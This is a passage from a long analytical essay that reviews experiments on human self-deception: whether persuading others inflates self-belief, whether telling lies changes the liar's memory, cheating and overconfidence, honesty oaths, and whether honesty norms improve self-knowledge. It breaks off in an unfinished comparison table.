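This point has some merit. Von Hippel and Trivers's complaint about earlier laboratory studies also applies here, since the speakers were strangers whom the viewers could not question. The speakers also lied about a news story at the experimenters' invitation, so they had little reason to feel guilty, and they could lose only $10.

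But relatives and friends can also find out the truth without relying on how a person looks or sounds, so it is not obvious that self-deception would be more useful in a family than among strangers. An experiment with friends or couples, who could question each other and had something real to lose, would be a much better test than more videos. For job interviews, sales and online dating, experiments with strangers are a fair test, and the advantage of sincerity over a competent lie looks small there.

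### How large the effects are

Dividing each effect by the spread of people's answers makes it easier to compare studies that used different scales. Schwardmann and colleagues did this for their own work and for earlier experiments. The last column converts the result into a comparison of two people picked at random, one from each group. The figure would be 50% if persuasion had no effect. This conversion assumes that answers follow a bell curve.

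| Study | Belief | Effect, in standard deviations | How often the person expected to hold the more favourable belief does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwardmann and van der Weele, both experiments | Being in the top two | 0.31 | 59% |
| Soldà and colleagues, online | Own test score | 0.11 | 53% |
| Schwardmann and colleagues, debates | Convenient facts | 0.26 | 57% |
| Schwardmann and colleagues, debates | Strength of the motion | 0.23 | 56% |

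The figures for the debates measure the gap between people who had reasons to move in opposite directions. Each debater probably moved only about half that far relative to someone who had no side to argue.

Several older laboratory experiments found much larger effects, and the average effect in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues compared was 0.87. They mention two likely reasons for the difference: researchers may have chosen topics on which people easily talk themselves into things, and journals are more willing to publish striking results. When another team repeated one of the older experiments, in which people argued about a fair settlement in an invented trial, the effects were about half their original size.

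In the Munich study, the prospect of an interview raised contestants' confidence by 4.2 points in one experiment and 6.4 in the other, and each point of confidence raised an employer's rating by about 0.32. If confidence from wishful thinking works as well as confidence from a black ball, contestants who deceived themselves gained 1 to 2 points on a 100-point scale, which would rarely decide who gets a job.

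Natural selection can add up slight differences over many generations, so a small advantage could still matter if false beliefs did less harm than good. The harm in these experiments was also small. In the online debates, judges had a 69% chance of winning the prize for accuracy and debaters about 65%, and some of that difference may reflect the judges' greater knowledge. But we can't infer from a €50 prize how much a false belief about one's own strength would have harmed a person about to start a fight.

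In the Munich experiments, expecting an interview accounted for between a third and three fifths of the contestants' overconfidence. Students who knew nothing about an interview overestimated their chances by 7.8 points in the original experiment, and expecting one added 4.2. In the repeat experiment, the figures were 4.4 and 6.4. Defenders of the strategic view can argue that the rest also comes from the need to persuade, because students have spent years trying to impress people and bring the habit into the laboratory. That may be so, but students might also overrate themselves because it is pleasant, or because they remember the puzzles they solved better than the ones they didn't.

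## Whether telling lies changes what the liar believes

The debaters and the Munich contestants changed their beliefs before they had tried to persuade anyone, but the woman who nearly missed her flight came to believe her story about the closing door only after she had told it.

A lie could become a belief in at least three ways. Suppose a woman lies to her friends about how calm she was in a crisis at an airport. She might later mistake her memory of telling the story for a memory of what happened. She might feel bad about misleading her friends and relieve the feeling by deciding that the story was more or less true. Or she might take credit for what the lie brought her. If her friends admire her calm, she may conclude that she is good in a crisis, just as a student who copies his answers may conclude from his mark that he is clever.

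### Mistaking the story for the event

Source monitoring is judging where a memory came from, such as a real event or imagination. People seem to judge this partly by the memory's qualities. They tend to think a memory comes from a real event if it is full of sights, sounds and places, and that they made it up if they remember the mental work of putting it together.

Lying could push this judgement either way. When a friend asks the woman which gate it was and who else was there, she invents answers, and her false memory becomes as detailed as a real one. But inventing answers takes effort, and if she remembers that effort, she will know she made the story up.

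Polage (2017), in *The Effect of Telling Lies on Belief in the Truth*, describes earlier experiments in which people came to believe inventions without lying to anyone. In one, participants had to describe entire events that they had never witnessed, and over time half of them developed false memories of the events. In another, people who made up a description of a robber they had seen on video had trouble remembering the robber's real appearance. Polage wanted to know whether telling someone that the invention is true has a further effect.

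Forty-five students rated how sure they were that various events had happened to them before the age of ten, from 1 (definitely did not happen) to 8 (definitely did). For each student, the experimenter picked four events that the student was fairly sure had not happened, ideally ones rated 2, and randomly assigned one to each of four treatments. The student wrote a false account of the first event and later told it to an interviewer, told the interviewer a false account of the second without preparation, wrote a false account of the third but never told it, and did nothing with the fourth. Each account answered the same eight questions, such as where the student had been and how the event had felt. The students believed that the interviewer was trying to catch them lying, and they were told to be as convincing as they could.

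Two weeks later, the students rated the events again. The table shows how far their ratings rose on average.

| | Wrote an account first | Did not write one |
|---|---|---|
| Told the interviewer | 1.51 | 1.02 |
| Did not tell the interviewer | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Ratings rose by an average of 1.27 points for events the students had lied about and 0.62 points for other events. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time. Writing an account made no clear difference.

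Ratings of the untouched events also rose, by 0.44, probably because the experimenter had picked events with low ratings, which had more room to rise than to fall. The effect of lying is therefore the gap of 0.65 points. A student who started at 2 would end at about 3.3 after lying about the event and at about 2.6 otherwise. Both ratings still mean that the event probably did not happen, so on average the liars had become less sure of the truth without coming to believe the lie.

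Polage concludes that deceiving someone changes belief in a way that making up a story does not, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Students who wrote an account and then told it had gone through the eight questions twice, while those who only wrote it had gone through them once. The fairest comparison, between events that students only told (1.02) and events that they only wrote about (0.80), shows a small difference. Saying something aloud also makes it easier to remember, whether or not it is a lie. Polage acknowledges this, and also that some students may have kept up the lie at the second session or given the answers they thought the researcher wanted.

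The students also varied widely around these averages. The standard deviations were around 2 points, more than the average rise in every cell of the table, so some students probably became more certain that the event had not happened. Polage had seen this in a 2004 study, whose title includes the question "Fabrication deflation?" Some participants believed their lies less afterwards, while others came to believe them fully. Perhaps those who believed their lies less remembered the work of inventing the story, and the others did not.

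Another study by Polage, from 2012, found that people who lied often were more likely to believe their lies. Yudkowsky would expect this if lying were a habit that spread from speech to thought. But the result could also be explained without a circuit for lying. The same study found that people believed their inventions more when they were worse at source monitoring, which is identifying where a memory came from. Frequent liars might also have more finished stories in memory, which they can tell with so little effort that they don't later remember making them up.

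### Which lies are likely to mislead the liar

If this account is right, detailed, plausible lies about events the liar remembers poorly are the most likely to distort his memory. Polage's students lied about their early childhood and had few clear memories of it to contradict the lies. A man who claims he was in Paris yesterday, when he was at his desk, remembers the truth much better and can compare the lie with it. People also rarely come to believe in events that seem implausible.

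Liars may be especially likely to come to believe lies made from true material. Polage cites research showing that liars often recycle true stories. If the woman once saw a door close on another passenger, she can borrow the scene for her own flight, including the airline employee's face. She then has nothing to invent, so she will later remember little effort in making up the story, and most of its details really are memories.

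A flat denial works differently because the liar invents no scene that he could later mistake for a memory. The psychologist Henry Otgaar and his colleagues found that people who falsely deny details tend to forget having discussed them, but mostly still remember the details themselves. A man who falsely says "I never met her" may later insist sincerely that nobody ever asked him about the woman, while remembering that he met her. His insistence could look like another lie, but forgetting the conversation does little to change what he believes about the past.

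The embezzler seems fairly safe from this kind of confusion, because each time he checks his false figures against the real ones, he strengthens his memory of both.

Even when a lie distorts memory, the liar may be mistaken rather than self-deceived, because people can confuse the source of a memory without any motive to do so. The participants who had to describe events they had never seen had no obvious wish for those events to be real. So lying can make someone's memory of his own past less accurate without making him more inclined to believe what he wants.

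### Believing the lie to excuse it

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in the 1950s that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. They reduce it by changing whatever is easiest to change. Taking back a lie is embarrassing, so a liar can instead decide that what he said wasn't so far from the truth.

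In an experiment that Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959, students spent an hour on a very dull task and were then paid either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. According to the theory, $20 was enough to justify the lie, but $1 was not, so the students who received $1 justified it by coming to see the task as more enjoyable.

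Researchers later developed a version called induced compliance, in which participants write an essay against their own view. The experimenter tells some participants they are free to refuse and gives others little choice. The theory predicts that those who feel free will change their attitudes more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in 39 laboratories, using a design modelled on a 1983 study by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, whose two experiments had 30 participants each. They recruited 4,898 people and analysed the answers of 3,822 in the largest study of cognitive dissonance ever conducted. Some participants wrote an essay against their own view and were reminded that they could refuse, some were given little choice about writing one, and some wrote about a neutral subject.

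The reminder of free choice made no significant difference to attitudes. But people who argued against their own view, with or without the reminder, ended up less opposed to the position they had defended than people who wrote the neutral essay.

Since then, the dispute has mostly been about whether people in the low-choice group felt they had no choice. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answer the critics on behalf of the team that ran the study. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones had pointed out that the low-choice participants rated their freedom at about the middle of the scale. If they felt fairly free, they may have felt dissonance too, and both groups would then have changed their attitudes for the reason Festinger gave. Another group of critics suggested that modern consent forms, which stress that taking part is voluntary, make everyone in an experiment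 feel free. They also found that essay writers who felt freer changed their attitudes more.

Sleegers and colleagues reply that nine earlier studies reported an even greater feeling of freedom in the low-choice group, yet the researchers still took the results as support for the theory. They also doubt that the link between feeling free and changing one's attitude shows cause and effect, because someone with strong opinions might both feel forced by the assignment and keep their original view. The critics offered other explanations for the failure, including overly long essays and stress from the COVID-19 pandemic. Sleegers and colleagues suspect that nobody would have raised these objections if the experiment had worked.

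Sleegers and colleagues' best argument is that the older studies were too small. They found 104 that used such essays, and the typical one had 13.5 people per group. A study needs 86 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size usual in social psychology. With 13 or 14, it would miss such an effect about four times in five. A long run of positive results from such small studies suggests that many negative ones went unpublished. This doesn't refute Festinger's theory, and Sleegers and colleagues don't claim that it does. But free choice deserves little weight until a large study shows that it matters.

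The more important result for whether lying changes belief is that writing the essay changed attitudes at all. There are at least three possible reasons. The writers in both groups may have felt dissonance, as the Harmon-Joneses think. They may have thought of good arguments they had never considered, as the experienced debaters probably did. Or they may have reported a milder attitude to seem consistent to the experimenter.

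The second reason seems the most likely, because a person who has to look for arguments for a policy he dislikes may find a good one.

Experiments in which people write essays against their own views may be better evidence about arguing than about lying. The experimenter requested the essay and isn't deceived by it, just as nobody is deceived when a barrister defends a client. Festinger and Carlsmith's students, by contrast, misled someone who took them at their word. A large replication of their experiment would therefore teach us more about lying than further essay experiments would.

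Dissonance might also affect memory. Polage suggests that liars who feel guilty have a reason to forget that they lied, and found in 2012 that people who were more uncomfortable about lying were more likely to believe their lies. Polage also cites a study in which people who read an honour code remembered less of it if they then cheated. But Stanley, Stone and Marsh (2020), in *Cheaters claim they knew the answers all along*, warn that such findings do not always replicate.

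If guilt does turn lies into beliefs, a norm against lying would prevent some lies, but it could also make people who lied anyway feel guiltier and give them more reason to believe what they had said. This resembles the trade-off view, except that the distorted belief follows the lie instead of replacing it.

### Taking credit for cheating

In *Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception*, Chance, Norton and colleagues (2011) tested whether students who copy answers still treat their marks as a sign of ability, even though they know, at least for a moment, where the answers came from. In their answer-key method, only some participants have the answers to a first test, and then everyone predicts their score on a second. Jian and colleagues later used this method to measure mental effort.

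National Geographic's *People don’t know when they’re lying to themselves* describes the experiments. In the first, with 76 students, those who had seen the answers to the first test expected to get 81% on the second, and the others expected 72%. In another experiment, students took the second test and the two groups did equally well. Chance and colleagues also offered a new group up to $20, depending on their scores and how accurately they predicted them. Those who had seen the answers still overestimated their scores and earned less as a result, which makes it unlikely that they were only boasting.

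When 36 people imagined taking the tests, they expected the answers to raise their first score but not their prediction for the second, so people don't seem to foresee this mistake. In another result, some students received a certificate for their above-average score. Those who had used the answers then raised their predictions further, while the certificate had no effect on honest students. This suggests how lying and self-deception might reinforce each other, as they did for Eleanor, who came to believe in her own brilliance because she had fooled her friends into admiring it.

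The method leaves some doubt about whether the students cheated. Their instructions said they could check their answers but should do their own work. Chance, Gino and colleagues (2015), in *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, asked 65 outsiders to describe people who scored higher under these conditions, and 86% used words such as "cheating" or "dishonest". But a student who glanced at an answer and thought "I was about to write that" would have deceived himself first and, as a result, handed in a misleading test without meaning to deceive anyone.

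### How long the inflated belief lasts

In the 2015 research, 71 people took four ten-question tests, and about half of them had the answers to the first test. The table shows how many points each group then overestimated its score by.

| Test | Had answers on the first test | Never had answers |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1.34 | 0.46 |
| Third | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Fourth | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The answers raised scores on the first test by about 3.4 points but predictions for the second by only 0.8. People therefore discounted about three quarters of their unearned points, which suggests that they knew very well the answers had helped them but underestimated how much. After two tests without the answers, their remaining error was no longer statistically significant.

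In a second study, with 148 people, Chance and colleagues gave answers to the same group again on the third test. On the fourth, this group overestimated its score by 0.47 points, and they concluded that self-deception had revived. But that is only slightly more than the 0.42 points that counted as a full recovery in the first study. The second study had more than twice as many people with answers, so a gap that size was easier to detect. It is not clear that a second chance to cheat undid what people had learned.

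Among the 36 people who had seen answers, those who scored higher on the self-deception part of Paulhus's questionnaire overestimated their second test score more (a correlation of 0.40). Scores on impression management, the part meant to measure deliberate exaggeration, had no significant relationship with overestimation. If a single process produced both kinds of lie, we might expect both scores to predict overestimation, though 36 people are too few to rule out a modest link with impression management.

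Liu, Ding and colleagues, in *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception*, tried to speed up the recovery by telling people that their scores were below average. Their 64 Chinese students judged which side of an image contained more dots. Predictions fell after this feedback, but every student did the round with feedback second, after a round without it. Students who had seen answers overestimated their second test by 5.5 points out of 20 in the first round. In the second round, they overestimated it by 3.0 points before receiving any feedback, so practice must explain some of the improvement. Students who never saw answers were also too optimistic, by 3.5 points in the first round, so feedback may correct ordinary overconfidence as much as self-deception.

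### Whether the effect is real

Francesca Gino, who worked on both sets of experiments by Chance and colleagues, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which Gino denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint work, the three other researchers say Gino did not help collect the data for either 2015 study. Independent replications are a better test in any case, but their results conflict.

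In *People who cheat on tests accurately predict their performance on future tests*, Undorf, Mah and colleagues report four preregistered experiments with 494 people in total. Three of the experiments asked people to predict their overall score, and cheating made them overconfident in only one. In the two that asked about individual questions, cheating did not make predictions less accurate. The pooled evidence from all four experiments favoured no effect.

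One possible reason is that their participants could not easily overlook what they were doing. In the first experiment, people had to move the mouse over a box to reveal each answer, whereas Chance's participants only had to glance down the page. This would fit the earlier finding that people deceived themselves only when answer cues were easy to access. It would also fit Mele's account, because people can misread ambiguous evidence more easily than clear evidence. But this explanation came after the results, and testing it would require comparing the two layouts directly.

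Dommer (2025) found the effect again in *Acting Immorally to Self-Enhance*, which examines why people cheat when there is nothing to win. Penn State, where Dommer works, gives crosswords, Wordle and calorie counting as examples. *Self-deception*, an article by The Brighter Side of News, describes the four studies. In one, 195 adults took a ten-question intelligence test, and some could see the correct answers lightly highlighted. Those who could reported higher scores, expected to do well on a second test without highlighting, and then did worse than they had predicted. In another, people unscrambled words, and some saw the solution after three minutes. Those who did claimed to have solved more words and rated their own intelligence higher than the others did.

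Dommer reduced the cheating by having some participants read, before a test of financial knowledge, that most adults cannot pass a basic one. These participants also rated their own financial skills more modestly. Dommer thinks that being unsure of their ability made them want to find out the truth. The statement might also have lowered their opinion of themselves directly, since it implied that people like them usually fail.

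In another of Dommer's studies, one participant logged a plate of pancakes at the lowest of five possible calorie counts, though he had nobody to deceive but himself. This is a problem for any theory in which self-deception develops from deceiving others.

### Claiming to have known the answer

Stanley and colleagues asked people about each answer separately. They wrote 12 questions so obscure that nobody in a trial group could answer them, such as which fish was the first to have its genome sequenced (the pufferfish). They showed each answer upside down in a corner of the screen and told participants that looking at it was cheating. Participants later rated whether they had known each answer before the study, from 1 ("this was new to me") to 7 ("I actually knew this all along").

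In the first study, 147 Americans got 14% of these questions right, almost certainly by looking at the answers. They rated their earlier knowledge at 4.4 on average for those questions and at 1.3 for the rest. People often think they knew something all along once they have heard it, so a second study compared people who could cheat with people who saw each answer only after responding. Those who could cheat claimed more knowledge, averaging 1.89 compared with 1.25.

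These participants lost nothing by lying about what they knew, unlike the students whom Chance and colleagues paid for accurate predictions. Someone who has just broken a rule has an obvious reason to say that he knew about the pufferfish. Stanley and colleagues promised confidentiality, but some of the ratings may still be lies to cover an earlier lie.

The comparison also doesn't separate cheating from success. People who cheated had typed the right answer, while people in the other group had nearly always just got it wrong, which was evidence that they hadn't known it. A fairer test would add a third group that was allowed to use the answers. If that group took as much credit as the cheaters, the cause would be unearned success rather than dishonesty.

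### A cause is weaker than a shared process

All three routes from a lie to a false belief are compatible with the view that lying and self-deception are separate processes. Source confusion depends on ordinary memory. People who argue a case find reasons that favor their side. Cheaters who take credit for their success are using motivated reasoning, which is possible because the success is ambiguous.

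These experiments give little support to the strategic view. It predicts that people will believe a falsehood when they have someone to persuade, but Polage's students had finished their dealings with the interviewer two weeks before they gave their final ratings, and the students whom Chance paid for accuracy lost money by overestimating themselves. The certificate result fits the view slightly better, because the certificate came from an audience that the students had already convinced.

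The trade-off view implies that a person who lies openly should have little need to change what he believes. Polage's result is modest evidence against this for detailed stories about the distant past, but not for plain lies about facts the liar knows well. The man who advised Yudkowsky probably had such plain lies in mind.

Yudkowsky's view gets some practical support, because someone who never tells the story about the aircraft door can't come to believe it by telling it. But his view implies more. If lying exercises a general habit, telling the story should also make the woman less accurate about things she has never lied about, such as her driving or her marriage. Researchers studying all three routes looked for changes only in beliefs closely connected with the lie or the cheating. To test the larger claim, they could have half of a group tell small, convincing lies every day for a month,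 then pay everyone to estimate their own scores on an unrelated test.

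## Whether honesty norms make people more accurate about themselves

Telling small lies for a month might make people worse at judging themselves, even if a month of honesty wouldn't make them any better. Someone deciding how honest to be with others mostly wants to know whether the month of honesty would help.

### The ideal test

Researchers could recruit 800 people and ask half of them, chosen at random, to say nothing false or misleading to anyone for a month. The other half would follow an equally demanding rule, such as never complaining, so that both groups would have to watch what they said. Afterwards, everyone would take tests of skills people like to think they have, such as reasoning or a foreign language, and privately estimate their own scores. They would also predict how patient or generous their friends had rated them. The researchers would pay participants for accurate estimates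 and predictions.

With 400 people in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The prospect of persuading someone shifted people's beliefs by roughly that much in the Munich interviews and the debates.

The researchers should measure how far each estimate is from the truth, because a lower estimate isn't always more accurate. Suppose a man and a woman both deserve a score of 50, but he believes he deserves 60 and she believes she deserves 50. If the honesty rule makes everyone more modest and lowers all estimates by 10 points, average overconfidence falls and his estimate becomes correct, but hers becomes 10 points too low.

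A short search found no study that assigns people an honesty norm at random and then measures how accurate their beliefs about themselves are. Experiments on honesty oaths come closest, but they mostly measure what people do, not what they believe about themselves. Other experiments pay people for accurate beliefs about someone else. Studies that compare people who happened to lie with people who didn't are furthest from this design, since the two groups may differ in many other ways.

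### What people do under oath

In *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2026), 757 participants played a game between an advisor and an investor. The advisor privately looks at three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and tells the investor how many stars there are. If the investor invests, the advisor earns 230 tokens instead of 30. The computer then draws one of the cards, and the investor makes a profit only if it has a star.

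An advisor with one star can lie by announcing two or three. A blank card will expose him if he announced three, but it could just be bad luck if he announced two.

Without an oath, the rate of misreporting was 90%, although the instructions told advisors to report what they saw. Advisors who had to swear to tell the truth were much more honest. Those who lied anyway avoided lies that a blank card could expose, even when the investor didn't know about the oath and the researchers couldn't trace the lies to anyone.

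Kingsuwankul and colleagues conclude that these advisors were concerned with how they saw themselves. They compare such an advisor to a driver who scrapes a parked car and leaves without looking at his bumper. The driver knows he hit something, but he never sees the proof that would make him consider himself a destructive driver. This seems plausible. People who lie despite an oath are presumably those least bothered by lying, so we might have expected them to tell the boldest lies.

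If the interpretation is right, an oath gives the people who break it a reason to avoid clear evidence about themselves, much as the trade-off view would predict. But the advisors had seen their cards, so they knew when they were lying. To learn whether the oath distorted their self-models, we would need to know how they remembered their conduct afterwards. For example, researchers could pay them a week later to recall how many of their reports had been false.

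A much larger experiment, led by the psychologist Janis Zickfeld, compared 21 oaths. According to Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, 21,506 people in the United States and Britain earned money by sorting things quickly, then reported their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Among those who took no oath, 31.3% were dishonest, compared with 18.5% of those who took the most effective oath, which promised honesty about income from the sorting task.

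Oaths that appealed to people's self-image, with phrases such as "I am an honest person", had no significant effect. Oaths also worked less well when people took them before the sorting task than just before reporting their income. Both results suggest that a successful oath makes a particular lie harder to excuse at the moment of telling it. If an oath becomes less effective during one short task, it probably doesn't do much to change how people see themselves in general.

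People also seem to interpret an oath according to its purpose. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, business students who swore to tell the truth lied less when a lie would hurt the other person, but they told mutually beneficial lies about as often as before. They may not have considered these lies dishonest. That would be a reasonable way to read an oath, but it lets each person decide which falsehoods the oath covers.

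Reminders of morality have a worse record than oaths. In an experiment associated with the psychologist Dan Ariely, people tried to recall the Ten Commandments before grading their own tests, and this seemed to reduce cheating. The philosopher Christian Miller, interviewed for Clearer Thinking's *Are we in an honesty crisis?* (2026), says the result did not replicate. He thinks honour codes do better, and describes a study in which signing one brought people's claimed scores down to the level of those who couldn't cheat. Zickfeld's results make it plausible that a signed promise helps, though more than half of the dishonesty remained even with the best of the 21 oaths.

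### Remembering one's own dishonesty

Self-knowledge might also support honesty, if people become more honest when made to notice their own dishonesty. In *The Effect of Self-Awareness and Competition on Dishonesty*, Çıbık and Sgroi (2021) had some participants write about something they had done in the past year, which was either an occasion when they were completely honest, a harmless act of dishonesty or a dishonest act that hurt another person. A control group wrote nothing.

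Participants then had chances to lie for money. In one task, they looked for pairs of numbers that add up to 10 and reported how many they had found, and nobody checked their reports. In another, they could see which of two options would pay a partner more, and sent the partner a true or a false message about it. A second group did the number task as a tournament, in which only those whose reported scores were in the top half won a prize. The table gives the results when the stakes were low.

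| Task | Wrote nothing | Wrote about past conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs claimed, paid for each one | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Pairs claimed, tournament | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Share who sent a false message | 39% | 53% |

Çıbık and Sgroi conclude in their summary that awareness of past dishonesty makes people more honest when they act alone but less honest when they compete. The tournament results do not fit this, because the tournament was the most openly competitive of the three tasks, yet people who had written about themselves made much lower claims in it. They were less honest only when they sent a message to a partner. Çıbık and Sgroi offer other explanations that fit this task better. The false message was one of the two choices on the screen, which may have made it feel like a move in a game, and the partner made the final decision, so the sender could feel less responsible.

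Awareness of dishonesty also probably had little to do with it. People who wrote about being honest sent false messages at least as often as those who wrote about being dishonest (58%, compared with 51% and 50%).

The lower claims in the number tasks may reflect who was excluded rather than any effect of the writing. The researchers removed everyone who had written something irrelevant, and only people in the writing groups could fail this check. They removed about 26% of the writers from the first set of participants and 56% from the tournament. People who write something irrelevant may well be the same people who claim to have found 15 pairs when there were only 10. If so, the control group's average claim would have been higher even if the writing had no effect, because that group kept its careless members. The gap was largest in the tournament, where the researchers removed the largest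 share of writers, which fits this explanation. The exclusions do not easily explain the increase in false messages.

The experiment gives only weak evidence that self-awareness makes people honest, and even a clear result would not have shown whether honesty makes people self-aware.

### Adjusting one's view of the norm

People who want to lie without breaking a norm can persuade themselves that nobody follows it. In *It's Not A Lie If You Believe It*, Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger (2019) tested this by having participants roll an electronic die once and report the number. Reporting a five earned 25 cents and any other number earned nothing, so about 17% would report a five if everyone were honest.

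Before rolling, some participants had to say whether most people in a similar study had lied for their own benefit. A correct answer earned another 25 cents. All of them had heard how the die task worked, but only half knew they would soon do it themselves.

| | Knew they would roll the die | Did not know yet |
|---|---|---|
| Said that most people had lied | 62.7% | 38.1% |
| Later reported a five | 40.5% | 21.4% |

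Most people had not lied, so participants who knew they could soon lie were wrong more often and lost money as a result. Bicchieri and colleagues conclude that these participants distorted their beliefs in order to feel free to lie.

Other participants were asked what most people had approved of. Their answers barely changed when they knew about the die (39.4% and 34.9% gave the more permissive answer), and they lied at about the same rate either way. Bicchieri and colleagues think these people had no need to distort anything, because one can believe that most people disapprove of lying and still believe that most people lie. A further experiment supported this by telling 300 new participants either what most people had done or what most had approved of. Of those told that most people had been honest, 77% inferred that most disapproved of lying, but only 48% of those told that most disapproved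 inferred that most had been honest.

The main result has a more innocent explanation. Someone about to roll the die may imagine doing it, notice how tempting the lie is, and conclude that others probably gave in. That would be a mistake, but not obviously a motivated one. It would also affect beliefs about what people do more than beliefs about what they approve of. The experiment can't easily separate the two explanations, since knowing about the die gave people both a motive and something to imagine.

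Whichever is right, the order of events mattered. People who had already said that most others were honest, before they had any reason to think otherwise, were less likely to lie afterwards. Kingsuwankul and colleagues cite similar evidence that advisers find it harder to deceive themselves if they have to evaluate the options before learning which one they will be paid to recommend. People who want to see themselves accurately can apply this by writing down their judgement before they know what they would like it to be.

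These results concern a norm that people follow only if others do. Someone who believes they must never lie, whatever others do, gains nothing by convincing themselves that everybody lies. In the model that Bicchieri and colleagues use, such people don't distort their beliefs. Yudkowsky's rule against literal falsehood also applies regardless of what others do, so it should remove one motive for self-deception.

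Someone bound by an unconditional rule can still persuade himself that what he is about to say isn't really false. *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information* describes an experiment in which people rolled a die three times but were supposed to report only the first roll. They lied more than people who rolled once, and they seem to have reported the highest of the three numbers. Because they had seen that number, reporting it apparently felt less like making one up. Miller gives a similar account of cheating on tests, where people add a few points that they can tell themselves they nearly earned.

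People are therefore tempted to misjudge others under a conditional norm and their own statements under a strict one, and misjudging their own statements does more harm to their self-model.

### Thinking badly of someone in order to take from them

People can also excuse selfishness by deciding that its victim deserves it. The best-known experiment on this appeared in *Conveniently Upset* (2015), after an earlier draft by Di Tella and Perez-Truglia (2011). In each pair, an allocator divided 20 tokens between herself and a seller. Meanwhile, the seller chose whether to cash in the tokens for $2 each, which helped both of them, or for $1 each plus a private payment of $10 to himself.

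Some allocators could take up to eight of the seller's tokens and others only two. The sellers didn't know these limits, so the limits gave allocators no information about how their sellers would behave. Yet allocators who could take eight tokens took more and were also more likely to believe that the seller had accepted the private payment.

Later studies only partly agree. *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that allocators who could take more tokens thought worse of their own seller, although the evidence was weaker than in the original. Their beliefs about sellers in general did not change. *Upset but (almost) correct* (Verrina, 2023) changed some details of the game and found the opposite pattern. In that version, 57% of allocators who could take eight tokens thought their seller had chosen the private payment,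 compared with 86% of those who could take only two.

In Verrina's experiment, 80% of the sellers really had chosen it, so the allocators with the harsher opinion were closer to the truth. Verrina also discusses a replication by Ging-Jehli and colleagues in which allocators who could take more thought worse of sellers than the other allocators did, but no worse than uninvolved outsiders did. The allocators who could take more also had more accurate beliefs than the other allocators. A difference between two groups shows that something affected their beliefs, but it doesn't show which group is deceiving itself. The ideal test would have the same problem if it compared only average self-ratings.

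Ahumada and colleagues also tested whether people who make one kind of excuse tend to make others. Besides the token game, they used an experiment in which people could cite a small risk as a reason not to give to charity, and another in which people could avoid finding out whether a choice would hurt someone. People who used one kind of excuse were no more likely to use another, and if anything were less likely. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's view, because a general habit of distortion should show up in all three experiments. But the researchers point out that people may feel able to use only so many excuses in front of the same experimenter, so the result doesn't rule out such a habit.

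### Feeling worse after a lie

Lying seems to make people like themselves less. Across four studies with 783 participants, Preuter, Jaeger and Stel (2023), in *The costs of lying*, found lower self-esteem among people who had lied. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *New research brings to light the psychological costs of lying*, describes the last study, in which 100 people kept a diary for five days. Their self-esteem was lower on days when they lied than on the day before, whether they lied to help themselves or to spare someone's feelings. Low self-esteem on one day did not predict lying on the next.

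A drop in self-esteem after lying doesn't show that a person has corrected her opinion of her own honesty. Self-esteem is how much she likes herself, and it can fall without any of her beliefs becoming more accurate. Suppose a woman tells a friend that she loves the friend's new dress, and feels bad about the lie all evening. She already knew that she tells this sort of lie. If she now decides that she is a fraud, her view of herself has become less accurate, because one kind remark about a dress is poor evidence of that.

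The lie may not have caused the feeling, either. In one situation from the first study, an employer asks a job applicant about experience he lacks. Lacking the experience could both lower his self-esteem and lead him to lie. The diary study compared people with themselves on other days, which rules out lasting differences between liars and truth-tellers as the explanation, but a bad day at work can still cause both a lie and a low mood.

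The studies also depend on people noticing and admitting their lies. A man who exaggerates every story he tells, and believes the exaggerated versions, would record no lies in his diary and feel fine about himself, so he would be counted as evidence that honest people like themselves.

Guilt can even make self-knowledge worse. *The Costs of Lying* (Preuter, 2021), a thesis with the same design, reports that liars considered lying more acceptable than truth-tellers did. This may be because people who already tolerate lying do it more, but some liars may have relaxed their standards to feel less guilty.

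### Whether honest people know themselves better

Honesty-Humility is a personality trait that combines sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. It has some connection with conduct, since the people who cheated most in Zickfeld's tax experiment tended to score low on it. If honesty helps self-knowledge, the way people describe themselves should match their friends' descriptions more closely when they score high on this trait.

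Even if frank people agreed more closely with their friends about what they themselves are like, the result would be hard to interpret. Frank people tell their friends more about themselves, so the agreement might arise because their friends know them unusually well, even if they know themselves no better than anyone else does. The trait also includes modesty. Most people overrate themselves on desirable qualities, so someone who is reluctant to boast will often be closer to the truth without having considered any evidence.

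Self-deception can also inflate the trait score, which usually comes from a questionnaire. *Lying about money and game points by men and women* compared how often people said they lied with how much they concealed from the other player in a bargaining game. People who admitted to frequent lying concealed more points, but when the game was about money, their answers did not predict how much they concealed. People's opinions of their own honesty therefore seem to be partly right, but less reliable when money is at stake.

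Without using a questionnaire, researchers could measure honesty by asking people to report private die rolls and self-knowledge by paying them to estimate their own scores, but the results would not show which of the two causes the other.

### Rules against falsehood and rewards for admitting error

Suppose a hospital forbids surgeons to lie about complications. After a patient has one, a colleague asks the surgeon whether she made a mistake, and she says she doesn't think so. She can say this truthfully because she hasn't watched the recording of the operation. At another hospital with the same rule, the staff also thank surgeons who find their own errors, and nobody loses a promotion for finding one, so a surgeon there has a reason to watch the recording.

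Both hospitals have an honesty norm, but the four views predict different things about them. Most entries below are inferences, because the views' defenders have written mainly about rules against lying.

| View | Norm that only forbids falsehood | Norm that also rewards admitting error or ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-process | People become more accurate. | The same, and probably more so. |
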